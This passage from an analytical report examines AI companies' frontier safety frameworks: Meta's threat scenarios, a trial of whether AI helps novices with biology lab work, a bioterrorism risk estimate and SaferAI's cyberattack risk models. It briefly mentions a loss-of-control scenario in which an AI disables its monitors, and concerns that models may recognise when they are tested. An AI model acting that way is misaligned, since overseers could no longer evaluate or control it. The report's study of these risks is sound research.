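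New scenarios could also come from periodic workshops, where internal and outside experts would look for outcomes and scenarios missing from the list. Meta would then design a test for each addition. It also planned an exercise before building any model that it expected to go well beyond the current frontier. But it didn't say how often it would hold the workshops, and it said their format could vary.

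### How the framework scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 and later revised, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI rated the frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Meta ranked fourth with 21%.

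Meta had the highest mark for risk modelling, at 41%. That mark has three components:

- Publication of risk models has a weight of 40%, and Meta scored 50%.
- Methodology also has a weight of 40%, and Meta scored 39%.
- Review by independent third parties has a weight of 20%, and Meta scored 25%.

Stelling and colleagues credited Meta with having a structured process for working with experts and with publishing scenarios for every outcome. Meta lost marks because it had no way to update its risk models with the results of adversarial testing and, like every other company, published no probability or severity scores for them. It also published its scenarios without detailed causal pathways. The study describes xAI's five-step account of how AI could be used to design biological or chemical weapons as the only risk model published in any of the frameworks. xAI scored 50% for publication, the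 same as Meta, but only 2% for methodology, because it hardly explained how it had arrived at its account.

The table compares the marks for risk modelling with those for coverage of known risks. The coverage marks depend on how many of the main risk domains a company includes and how well it justifies leaving others out.

| Company | Risk modelling | Publication of risk models | Coverage of known risks |
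|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 41% | 50% | 18% |
| xAI | 31% | 50% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 29% | 25% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 18% | 25% | 63% |
| G42 | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 25% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 13% | 25% | 43% |
| Amazon | 11% | 10% | 13% |
| Cohere | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 5% | 0% | 13% |
| Magic | 4% | 10% | 25% |
| Naver | 4% | 10% | 13% |

Meta had the most concrete scenarios but did poorly on coverage, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered more risks but modelled them less. Twelve companies are too few to establish a trade-off, and several did badly on both. Still, Meta's case fits the worry that making scenarios concrete reduces coverage, especially since its criteria exclude risks it can't simulate.

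The marks are based on what companies wrote in one document, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they scored whether commitments were present rather than how good they were. AI Lab Watch, a rating project that considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI develops risk models itself, so it probably values them highly. The 41% is therefore good evidence that Meta disclosed more about its scenarios than its competitors did, but weak evidence that Meta was safer.

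### Secrecy and scrutiny

Meta withheld the full steps of its scenarios and the full set of capabilities they require. It said it wanted to better understand how to balance transparency and security.

The company has good reason to withhold the steps, since a detailed pathway could show an attacker where most attempts fail. Even a complete list of tested scenarios could help an attacker by revealing what the company does not test.

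But without more detail, outsiders can't judge whether the list is any good. They don't know whether Meta chose its eight scenarios from ten candidates or two hundred. If an attack on a poorly defended hospital is missing, they can't tell whether Meta considered it implausible, couldn't simulate it or never thought of it. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 10% for justifying its exclusions, because it published criteria for inclusion without explaining why the missing categories failed to meet them.

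Under their own criteria, a company would publish a risk model for every domain with the dangerous details removed, along with its method, the experts involved and the scenarios it had identified, including those it decided not to prioritise. Independent experts would review the models and be accountable for their opinions. This goes well beyond the EU Code of Practice, which requires public summaries at most.

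Redacted publication seems right for most of the information outsiders need to check coverage, such as the number of scenarios considered and the reasons for excluding a category. Meta could have published both in 2025 at little risk. Checking whether a pathway is realistic requires more sensitive information, so confidential review by independent experts is the better option for that, though xAI's five steps suggest that companies can publish at least some pathways in general terms.

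### The 2026 revision

On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced the framework with a second version, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It keeps the six original outcomes and the original numbering of all eight scenarios, though it rewords many of them. It also adds two outcomes and four scenarios for loss of control, for a total of twelve scenarios under eight outcomes.

The new scenarios have no human threat actor, so Meta changed its definition of a threat scenario to include threat actors only "as relevant". In one scenario, an AI system disables the monitors that oversee it. The two new outcomes are losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. Meta listed these failures of control instead of the eventual harms because it considered many of those harms impossible to foresee.

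Meta still specifies no actor in the first cyber entry, but it has improved the entry in other ways. The outcome now includes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", and the target needs only the security typical for its kind. An attack on a hospital with ordinary defences would now fit if enough people died or the losses were large enough, although Meta gives no figures for either. Meta also changed the "net new" criterion to compare an outcome with what people could do without any general-purpose AI. Earlier models therefore no longer count as existing tools, which closes the gap in the 2025 version.

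The decision rule also changed. A model now counts as "high" risk if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to any scenario, meaning that it could be a material factor in it. A model counts as "critical" if continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if deployment would uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Meta also replaced "stop development" with "develop with mitigations", and "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations". These label changes matter less than their wording suggests, because the 2025 version also let Meta proceed once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. The lower bar for a high rating is probably the more important change.

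Meta now links some scenarios to published test results. For the first two cyber outcomes, testers begin with simple hacking challenges and give the model ten attempts at each. If it succeeds less than 75% of the time in every category, Meta rates the risk moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" until the model has completed harder tests, such as an attack on a realistic company network. The fraud scenario has no such threshold yet.

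The new list has a basic record-keeping flaw. It reuses the number TS.1.2 for a different scenario, so anyone tracking that entry from 2025 to 2026 would be comparing two different risks. In 2025, TS.1.2 was the second chemical and biological scenario and described low- and moderate-skill actors carrying out complex laboratory work. In 2026, it describes such actors increasing the impact of otherwise minor attacks. The change log covers the decision rule and the new risk domains but not this substitution, and it gives almost no reasons for the changes it does list.

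Meta has already applied the new framework to its models. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta announced that its Muse Spark model lacked the autonomy needed to pose loss-of-control risks. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risk acceptable in all three domains for use in Meta AI, the company's own assistant. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gave the same risk ratings to a version that reasons for longer and coordinates several AI agents.

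These reports give outsiders more evidence about test results, but the pathways remain secret. Meta's explanation for withholding the steps is almost word for word the one it gave fourteen months earlier, in 2025. It promises as much detail as possible in the reports but reserves the right to redact trade secrets, which is more to protect the company than the public. It also concedes that it can't claim to have anticipated every threat scenario.

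## The novice and the known pathogen as a tested scenario

Meta's chemical and biological scenarios involve small groups with low or moderate skill. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks include a similar entry, in which someone with little training uses a model to make a known kind of weapon. Researchers have tested part of this scenario by having novices work in a laboratory with and without AI. This is one of the few entries that readers can trace from a company's wording to an experiment and then to an estimate of risk.

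### How companies describe the novice

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides CBRN capabilities into three tiers and places the novice in the second. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons. Both companies pair a weaker actor with a known threat and a stronger actor with a new one, as the Frontier Model Forum did in its 2025 examples of threat modelling.

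| Entry | Actor | What the model makes possible | Baseline in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tier 2 | A novice, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None |
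| OpenAI, tier 3 | An expert, or the model working without people | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or making a regulated or new one from start to finish | None |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |

A tester would have to design a different experiment for each of the two novice entries, although they look almost the same. OpenAI's novice must have a relevant background, which seems to rule out a physics graduate who has never studied biology. Anthropic's example, a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), includes that graduate. Public discussion can define novices even more loosely. When OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models might soon provide "novice uplift", Fortune (2025)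 described the novices as people with limited scientific knowledge.

The entries also differ in what the actor and the model have to do. A test of OpenAI's entry can end once the participant has made the agent. Anthropic's actor may obtain an agent that somebody else made, and must also deploy it, so a laboratory experiment covers only part of that entry. OpenAI's model has to "enable" the novice, which suggests counting how many participants finish. Anthropic's has to "significantly help", which arguably includes helping a novice get much further than expected, even if the novice doesn't finish.

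The baseline determines what the comparison group may use. Under OpenAI's 2021 baseline, the group should work without any modern chatbot. Under Microsoft's moving baseline, it would have the best model anyone can download, so the measured uplift would probably be much smaller. Amazon's baseline is public research and existing tools, which could allow either setup, depending on whether "existing tools" includes other companies' models.

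Neither company specifies how many novices must succeed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an OpenAI document that uses the same definition, objects that the definition could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. In a population of 20 million graduates, 0.01% would be an alarming 2,000 people, but a tester would need about 10,000 participants to expect one success at that rate.

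Companies also change their entries. An earlier version of Anthropic's threshold covered all CBRN weapons and set no minimum level of damage. A model that helped a novice carry out a small chemical attack could have crossed the old threshold but probably wouldn't cross the current one. The company added a threshold for moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025 and revised the one for novel weapons in May 2026, according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone comparing test results from different years has to check that the entry still describes the same event.

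### The 2025 laboratory trial

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (Righetti, METR, 2026). It was unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to succeed at laboratory work, so Luca Righetti and the research group Active Site ran a trial that summer.

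*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked independently for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They received goals but no instructions. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

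The participants only partly matched the companies' definitions. Half studied biological subjects, about a third studied other STEM subjects, and 18% came from the humanities or elsewhere. OpenAI's definition fits mainly the first group, while Anthropic's fits the first two, although most participants were still undergraduates. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on the one task with enough successes to check.

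The researchers had registered their main measure in advance: the share of people who completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

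The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other measures favoured AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including one where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant across all participants, though the largest was significant among those who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

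A company could cite the completion rates to conclude that these models fell short of a threshold that requires a model to "enable" novices. If the threshold were "significantly help" instead, the company would have to decide whether the extra progress was significant, which the trial can't determine. The trial is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what beginners could do in a laboratory, but poor evidence that they made no difference.

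The trial may also have understated what the models could do. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. However, on the one task with enough data to check, people who used AI more did not do better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the models, was one of the two funders and was consulted on the design, but had no authority over it.

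### What the tests covered

Hong and colleagues tested only the laboratory work in the middle of the scenario. Their participants had no wish to hurt anyone and released nothing. The researchers supplied the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks, so nobody had to acquire anything, set up a workplace or carry the project through from start to finish. These choices made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. But the participants were barred from studying the tasks between sessions and had only eight weeks, whereas a real attacker could keep studying and take longer.

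AI has helped novices much more on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory trial. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. These tasks test knowledge and analysis but not manual laboratory skill. A company could therefore conclude that its model was close to the novice threshold if it relied on these tasks alone, or far from it if it relied on the laboratory trial. Both kinds of test are relevant to the scenario because an attacker would need to plan the work and carry it out, but neither measures the chance of doing both.

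*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a larger study, which tested a frontier model before its release. The researchers invited over 7,000 people and obtained 527 usable teams across the four CBRN domains. They divided the teams into three groups and measured uplift against internet access. They also set a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for their non-experts, which clearly improves on "basic technical background" by also specifying who is too skilled to count. They tried to balance the groups by previous experience with AI models, so that a group of unusually good users wouldn't make the model look more dangerous.

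Companies have also run trials. Hong and colleagues list one by Anthropic among earlier laboratory studies that were small, short or both. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an early pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, cautions that such experiments can take months to plan and run, which is a serious problem when models change so quickly. Two new models came out during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, and its participants used no model released after August 2025. Its result is therefore weak evidence about the models on sale in December 2026.

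### From a trial result to an estimate of risk

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, had already worked out what a more worrying result might mean. The report considers attacks by one to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation and cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. Its headline estimate depends on two hypothetical findings. In the first, a randomised trial shows that AI enables an additional 10% of STEM graduates to make a known virus. In the second, an expert panel judges AI-assisted attack plans to be "satisfactory".

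Righetti then combines six quantities. The table gives the rounded values for people with a STEM bachelor's degree.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Could a novice laboratory trial measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 20 million | 20 million | No |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% | Yes, at least partly |
| Share caught or stopped | 33% | 33% | No |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million | No |
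| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | No |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | No |

Righetti repeats the calculation for biologists with laboratory PhDs and for people with neither qualification, then adds the results. With AI and no further safeguards, the estimated annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The uncertainty is very large, with 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median probability was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it.

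Righetti values the additional expected deaths at about $100 billion a year, enough to count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. With a scenario entry like this, unlike a capability score, a company could compare a trial result with its own definition of unacceptable harm. Someone who disagrees with the estimate can also change one of the six quantities and see how much the total changes.

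Most of those quantities are judgements, however. One is that AI doubles the rate at which graduates and less qualified people attempt an attack. With the rounded figures, leaving both rates unchanged would lower the estimate with AI by somewhat less than half. A laboratory trial can't test this assumption because its volunteers aren't would-be attackers. Righetti also assumes that AI raises the share of people who could make the virus from 20% to 40% among biologists with PhDs and from 0.1% to 1% among less qualified people, and the hypothetical trial measures neither increase.

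Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. But the bound is too loose to show which of Righetti's two figures is more accurate. The chance of 20 years without such an epidemic would be about 97% if the annual probability were 0.15%, and still about 82% if it were 1.0%.

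The real trial doesn't rule out the hypothetical result either. Applying the top of Hong and colleagues' confidence interval to the internet group's success rate gives about 17% with AI, compared with 6.6% without it. The increase would be just over the 10 percentage points that Righetti treats as a cause for concern. The comparison is rough, because the trial's tasks were easier than making a dangerous virus. Still, a company shouldn't present the trial as proof that its models were below Righetti's threshold.

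Other forecasters expect a weaker link between laboratory results and risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey about the Active Site trial. Respondents predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. In Righetti's model, an elevenfold increase in the share of capable graduates accompanies roughly a sevenfold increase in risk. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, partly because a human-caused outbreak could also be an accident, but they suggest that an uplift figure from a trial is a poor substitute for a risk estimate.

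The same approach can work outside biology. Murray and colleagues discuss Righetti's report alongside GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by Halstead and Righetti. The second report models how AI might help people develop worms, programs that spread from computer to computer, that damage data.

### Who and what the entry leaves out

Righetti describes the chosen scenario, in which a novice makes a known pathogen to cause an epidemic, as one narrow pathway among many. The report's taxonomy of biological misuse lists five kinds of actor, five kinds of agent, four ways to acquire an agent and four routes to harm, which makes 400 combinations. Several of the omitted combinations are important, although many are implausible and a register doesn't need 400 biological entries.

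Skilled people may gain more from AI than novices do. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners often can't recognise a wrong answer or work out what to ask next, whereas trained researchers can. But novices could instead gain more, since experts have less to learn. Skilled people may also be more likely to attack, and Righetti assumes that biologists with PhDs are ten times as likely as STEM graduates to try in a given year. A novice trial gives almost no information about skilled people. Researchers could test this group with far fewer participants by comparing each biologist's performance on similar tasks with and without AI.

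The main trial also did not test groups, because its participants worked alone. Anthropic's definition covers "individuals or groups", and five beginners who divide the work and correct each other's mistakes might succeed where each would fail alone. Righetti leaves out larger organisations with dozens of specialists and purpose-built facilities, and suggests that the estimate is better seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

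New pathogens could matter more than known ones. Righetti's estimate of expected deaths rises from 14,000 to 50,000 a year when it includes AI that helps people identify or discover dangerous viruses. On those figures, most of the expected harm lies outside the scenario that researchers have tested most directly. OpenAI and Anthropic cover new threats in their higher thresholds, but testing for them is much harder. An assessor can compare a participant's work on a known pathogen with an established result. No such result exists for a new pathogen, and a realistic test could itself create the danger.

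None of the four entries covers accidents well. OpenAI's general definition of CBRN risk, like the EU Code's, includes "attacks or accidents", but OpenAI's second tier describes people creating threats. A well-meaning student who uses a model to attempt work beyond their skill isn't a threat actor, even though the consequences could be similar. The laboratory trial's evidence on how far beginners get with AI is relevant to such a student, but the entry gives a company no reason to use it to assess accidents.

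Trusted access is another gap here, as it is in the company evaluations that GovAI reviewed. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers. The trial combined a beginner's skills with the unfiltered access that a company might give an approved scientist. Someone with both that access and a scientist's skills would be more worrying, and neither company's novice entry covers this case.

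### The case for testing novices anyway

Righetti has good reason to begin with people acting alone. They are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has more room to change what they can do. They are also numerous. Righetti's model includes about 20 million people with STEM bachelor's degrees but only about 150,000 biologists with laboratory PhDs. If an AI model let even a modest share of those graduates do what only specialists can do now, police and intelligence services could no longer concentrate on a small number of experts.

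A model that can guide a novice through the whole process can probably help a more skilled person with at least some of it. A clear positive result from a test with novices would therefore justify safeguards for many kinds of user. A negative result is much less informative, because a model could fail to help a novice with basic laboratory skills and still help an expert with a difficult design problem.

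How close the boundary is depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn from experience and teachers. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on it as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work. The Active Site trial supports them on one task, where participants in both groups did much better than expected even though experts had thought it would depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But participants did much worse than expected on two other tasks, so the trial gives no reason to dismiss practical skill as a barrier.

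OpenAI's decision rule partly accounts for how one-sided the evidence is. The company treats the abilities a model shows in testing as a lower bound on what it can do, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. Under such a rule, an inconclusive novice trial is a reason to keep the safeguards.

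## SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios

SaferAI, the research group that rated the companies' safety frameworks, began with 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of cyberattack, selected nine, and built a numerical risk model for each. It also published its selection rules, its formula and many of its doubts, so its selection is probably the best-documented public case of reducing a large set of possible scenarios to a short list. Biological misuse presents a similar problem, since Righetti's taxonomy has 400 combinations and laboratory researchers have concentrated on one of them.

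The work appeared in two papers in December 2025. Murray and colleagues described the general method in one, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied it to cyberattacks.

### From 560 combinations to nine

The researchers describe an attack by its actor, target and type. They classify actors on RAND's five-level scale, which runs from amateur attempts by hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They drew targets from US and British government lists of critical infrastructure sectors, such as finance, healthcare and energy. Their attack types started from seven categories in a Google DeepMind study of real incidents.

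In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues give the total as 560 without showing the calculation. The US list has 16 sectors, and 5 × 16 × 7 = 560.

Any such total depends on how finely the analyst divides each dimension. In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues merged the sectors into four groups of similar targets, which would cut the total to 140. They also considered adding the attacker's intent and the target's level of defence as dimensions. Three levels of defence alone would have raised the original 560 combinations to 1,680. They left both dimensions out because they thought that the target largely determines its defences and that the actor and type of attack reveal the intent. The assumption about defences is doubtful, since two hospitals of the same size can have very different security.

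They then applied four rules:

- They favoured scenarios that had been common in the past.
- They removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.
- They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to give attackers noticeable help.
- They dropped scenarios that closely resembled others.

Four cybersecurity experts with complementary backgrounds helped them revise the list several times.

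These rules are sensible but leave enough to judgement that another team could follow them and choose a different nine scenarios. SaferAI could have measured how much the choices differ by giving the same 560 combinations to a second panel of experts. The cyber paper also doesn't report how many combinations each rule removed or which scenarios narrowly missed the list, so readers face the same difficulty as with Meta's eight scenarios.

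The rule on realism is the most questionable. Hobbyists generally can't attack critical infrastructure today, but an assessment of AI risk should cover whether AI might change that. Righetti, by contrast, chose people acting alone because AI has more room to help them. SaferAI had a practical reason to avoid such cases, since its method compares harm with AI to harm without it. If nobody currently attempts an attack, the baseline is zero and there is nothing to multiply. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that estimating a new type of attack is a different problem, and that threats nobody has imagined would need another approach.

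The rule on past prevalence also favours familiar attacks. Murray and colleagues concede this bias in the methodology paper, although they included a few novel features for variety. They thought the bias might be justified because they were looking only 12 months ahead, and entirely new scenarios would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk in that time. That assumption is reasonable for a one-year estimate, but it doesn't justify a company keeping the same list for several years.

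### The nine scenarios

| Scenario | Actor (RAND level) | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur (1) | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| 2 | Low to moderate capability (2) | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| 3 | Low to moderate capability (2) | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| 4 | Moderate capability (3) | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| 5 | Moderate capability (3) | A small company of this kind |
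| 6 | Moderate capability (3) | A large company of this kind |
| 7 | High capability (4) | A small critical infrastructure facility |
| 8 | High capability (4) | A large critical infrastructure facility |
| 9 | Top-priority state operation (5) | Organisations of interest to foreign states |

Scenarios 2 and 3 look identical here because they differ only in the type of attack. The researchers paired scenario 5 with 6, and 7 with 8, to see whether AI helps attackers move on to larger and better-defended targets. This in effect brought back size as a fourth dimension for these four scenarios.

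The nine scenarios cover only five of the 20 possible pairs of actor level and target group, because each of the five actor levels appears with only one of the four groups. No scenario covers the group made up of transport and emergency services. Real attackers do not keep to these pairs. In 2021, criminals demanding a ransom attacked the operator of a major US fuel pipeline, and the operator shut the pipeline down. Such an attack combines the motive of scenarios 5 and 6 with the kind of target in scenarios 7 and 8. A company that assigned one owner to each scenario might find that nobody was responsible for it.

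The model fits the ransom attack on a hospital better, with roughly the right actor and target, but it leaves out the worst harm, which is the death of patients. The researchers put healthcare among the organisations with money or valuable data, so a small hospital comes close to scenario 5 and a large one to scenario 6. But for simplicity they measured harm only in US dollars, while acknowledging that cyberattacks can kill people. A patient's death would therefore count only if someone assigned it a dollar value.

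A published scale for the actors is clearly better than phrases like "a criminal group of modest skill", because two companies can at least check that they mean the same level. But the scale is not a perfect fit. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that RAND developed it to describe people trying to steal AI models. When they reused SaferAI's scenarios, they changed the assumptions about resources and capabilities to suit people who misuse a model against others.

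### From a scenario to a number

Each of the nine risk models uses the same formula:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose AI raises each factor by half.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
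| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7.5% |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | About $101 million |

If each of the four factors rises by 50%, expected harm rises about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06). A model that helps attackers only moderately in each respect can therefore increase the total harm greatly. Errors also multiply, so an analyst who overestimates every factor by 50% will overestimate the harm about fivefold.

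Separating the factors also shows what kind of help from AI matters, which a capability score alone can't show. If AI mainly brings in new attackers, a provider might concentrate on who gets access, but limits on automated use could do more good if AI mainly lets existing attackers work faster.

The researchers break the probability of success down further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 broad categories. They include a category only if failure there would make the whole attack fail, then multiply the chances of success at each step, given success at the previous one. In a hypothetical attack with ten steps and an 80% chance of success at each, the attacker succeeds about 11% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 90%, that rises to about 35%. The calculation treats every step as either a success or a failure, although a real attacker may partly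 succeed, such as by completing a step but leaving evidence behind.

For the baseline without AI, the researchers relied on figures from security companies, government agencies, police and the media, mostly from the years before attackers widely used AI. These data are poor because attackers publish little, victims often keep quiet, and failed attempts rarely appear in statistics. One expert reviewed each baseline model. To test this process, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of them deliberately falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the right value.

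The baseline will also get harder to update. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and has several co-authors from SaferAI. It predicts that data on attacks carried out without AI will become scarce as attackers adopt AI in less obvious ways. Researchers may then be able to measure uplift only by recruiting participants, as Hong and colleagues did for biology.

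### Linking benchmark scores to the factors

Nobody has good data on how many more attacks succeed when criminals use a particular AI model. The researchers therefore used benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, as indirect evidence. They reviewed about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two that the best models were still far from completing. Cybench has 40 problems in the style of hacking competitions. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. At the time of the study, the best results they used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

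SaferAI matched each factor to the more relevant benchmark and picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. Experts imagined an AI model that could reliably solve a given task and everything easier, but usually failed at anything harder. They estimated how likely a criminal group with full use of that model would be to succeed at a particular step. The estimates at the five difficulty levels form a rough curve relating benchmark score to risk factor. A company can then test a new model and read an estimate off the curve without assembling the experts again.

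The approach is easy to repeat, but the experts had to extrapolate a long way from a test problem to the behaviour of criminals. Neither benchmark measures how well a model helps people deceive others, although some of the scenarios depend on that. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe broadly agreed that benchmarks need to be tailored to specific risk scenarios. They also worried that developers could optimise for the tests, and that models might recognise when they were being tested.

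### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts about scenario 5, in which attackers hold a small company to ransom, and obtained estimates from nine. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts explained their reasoning, discussed it in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then gave a second set of estimates. Ten factors at five levels of difficulty meant about 50 sets of estimates per expert for this scenario alone. The researchers reduced the work by skipping steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time.

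The experts agreed much more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement over quantities grew as they considered more capable AI. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas a number of attackers has no upper limit. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, estimated that a factor with AI would be a third of its baseline value without AI. Another gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of AI capability. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average did not always give wider ranges, so some were probably overconfident.

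Elicitation on this scale takes weeks or months, and the researchers did it for only one scenario. For the other eight, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

The researchers compared the simulated experts' estimates with the human experts' on scenario 5. The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. The simulated quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the harm were all 70% lower, the total would be about 37 times smaller. In the comparison itself, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

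Agreement with the nine human experts would not prove the simulated experts right, since the humans may have been wrong too. But the simulated experts also made logical errors, sometimes estimating less risk from a more capable AI even though they had been told it could do everything the weaker one could.

### Seven of nine

With the best AI of late 2025, estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for the amateurs in scenario 1. Estimated risk was considerably higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task on both benchmarks.

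The figure of seven out of nine is weak evidence of how often AI helps cyberattackers in general, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help. Six of the seven increases also come entirely from simulated experts, which weakens the evidence further.

Estimated harm fell in the two remaining scenarios, 6 and 9. One possible explanation, given in the simulated experts' rationales, is that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. The simulated experts tended to replace the baseline ranges, which often had a long tail of very large values, with narrower, more symmetrical ones.

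Suppose an attack typically costs its victim $1 million but has a 5% chance of costing $100 million, for an average of about $6 million. If an estimator predicts that AI will raise the typical cost to about $1.5 million but ignores the possible $100 million loss, the estimated average falls by three-quarters, even though the estimator expects a typical attack to do more damage.

Other results give little support to simple rules about who benefits from AI. Attackers' gains did not consistently rise or fall with skill. None of the four factors contributed most to the increase in every scenario, and attempts per attacker did not contribute most in any. The paired scenarios gave no clear sign that AI draws moderately capable attackers towards larger companies. For infrastructure, the estimated number of attackers grew more for large facilities than for small ones, but the number of successful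 attacks grew less.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They still consider the models useful for relative judgements, such as which risks to prioritise. That seems optimistic for comparisons between scenarios, because the statistical problem affected some scenarios more than others and enlarged the decreases in scenarios 6 and 9. Scenario 5 has the strongest evidence, and a defender could reasonably use it to see which steps most need attention.

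### How finely to divide an attack

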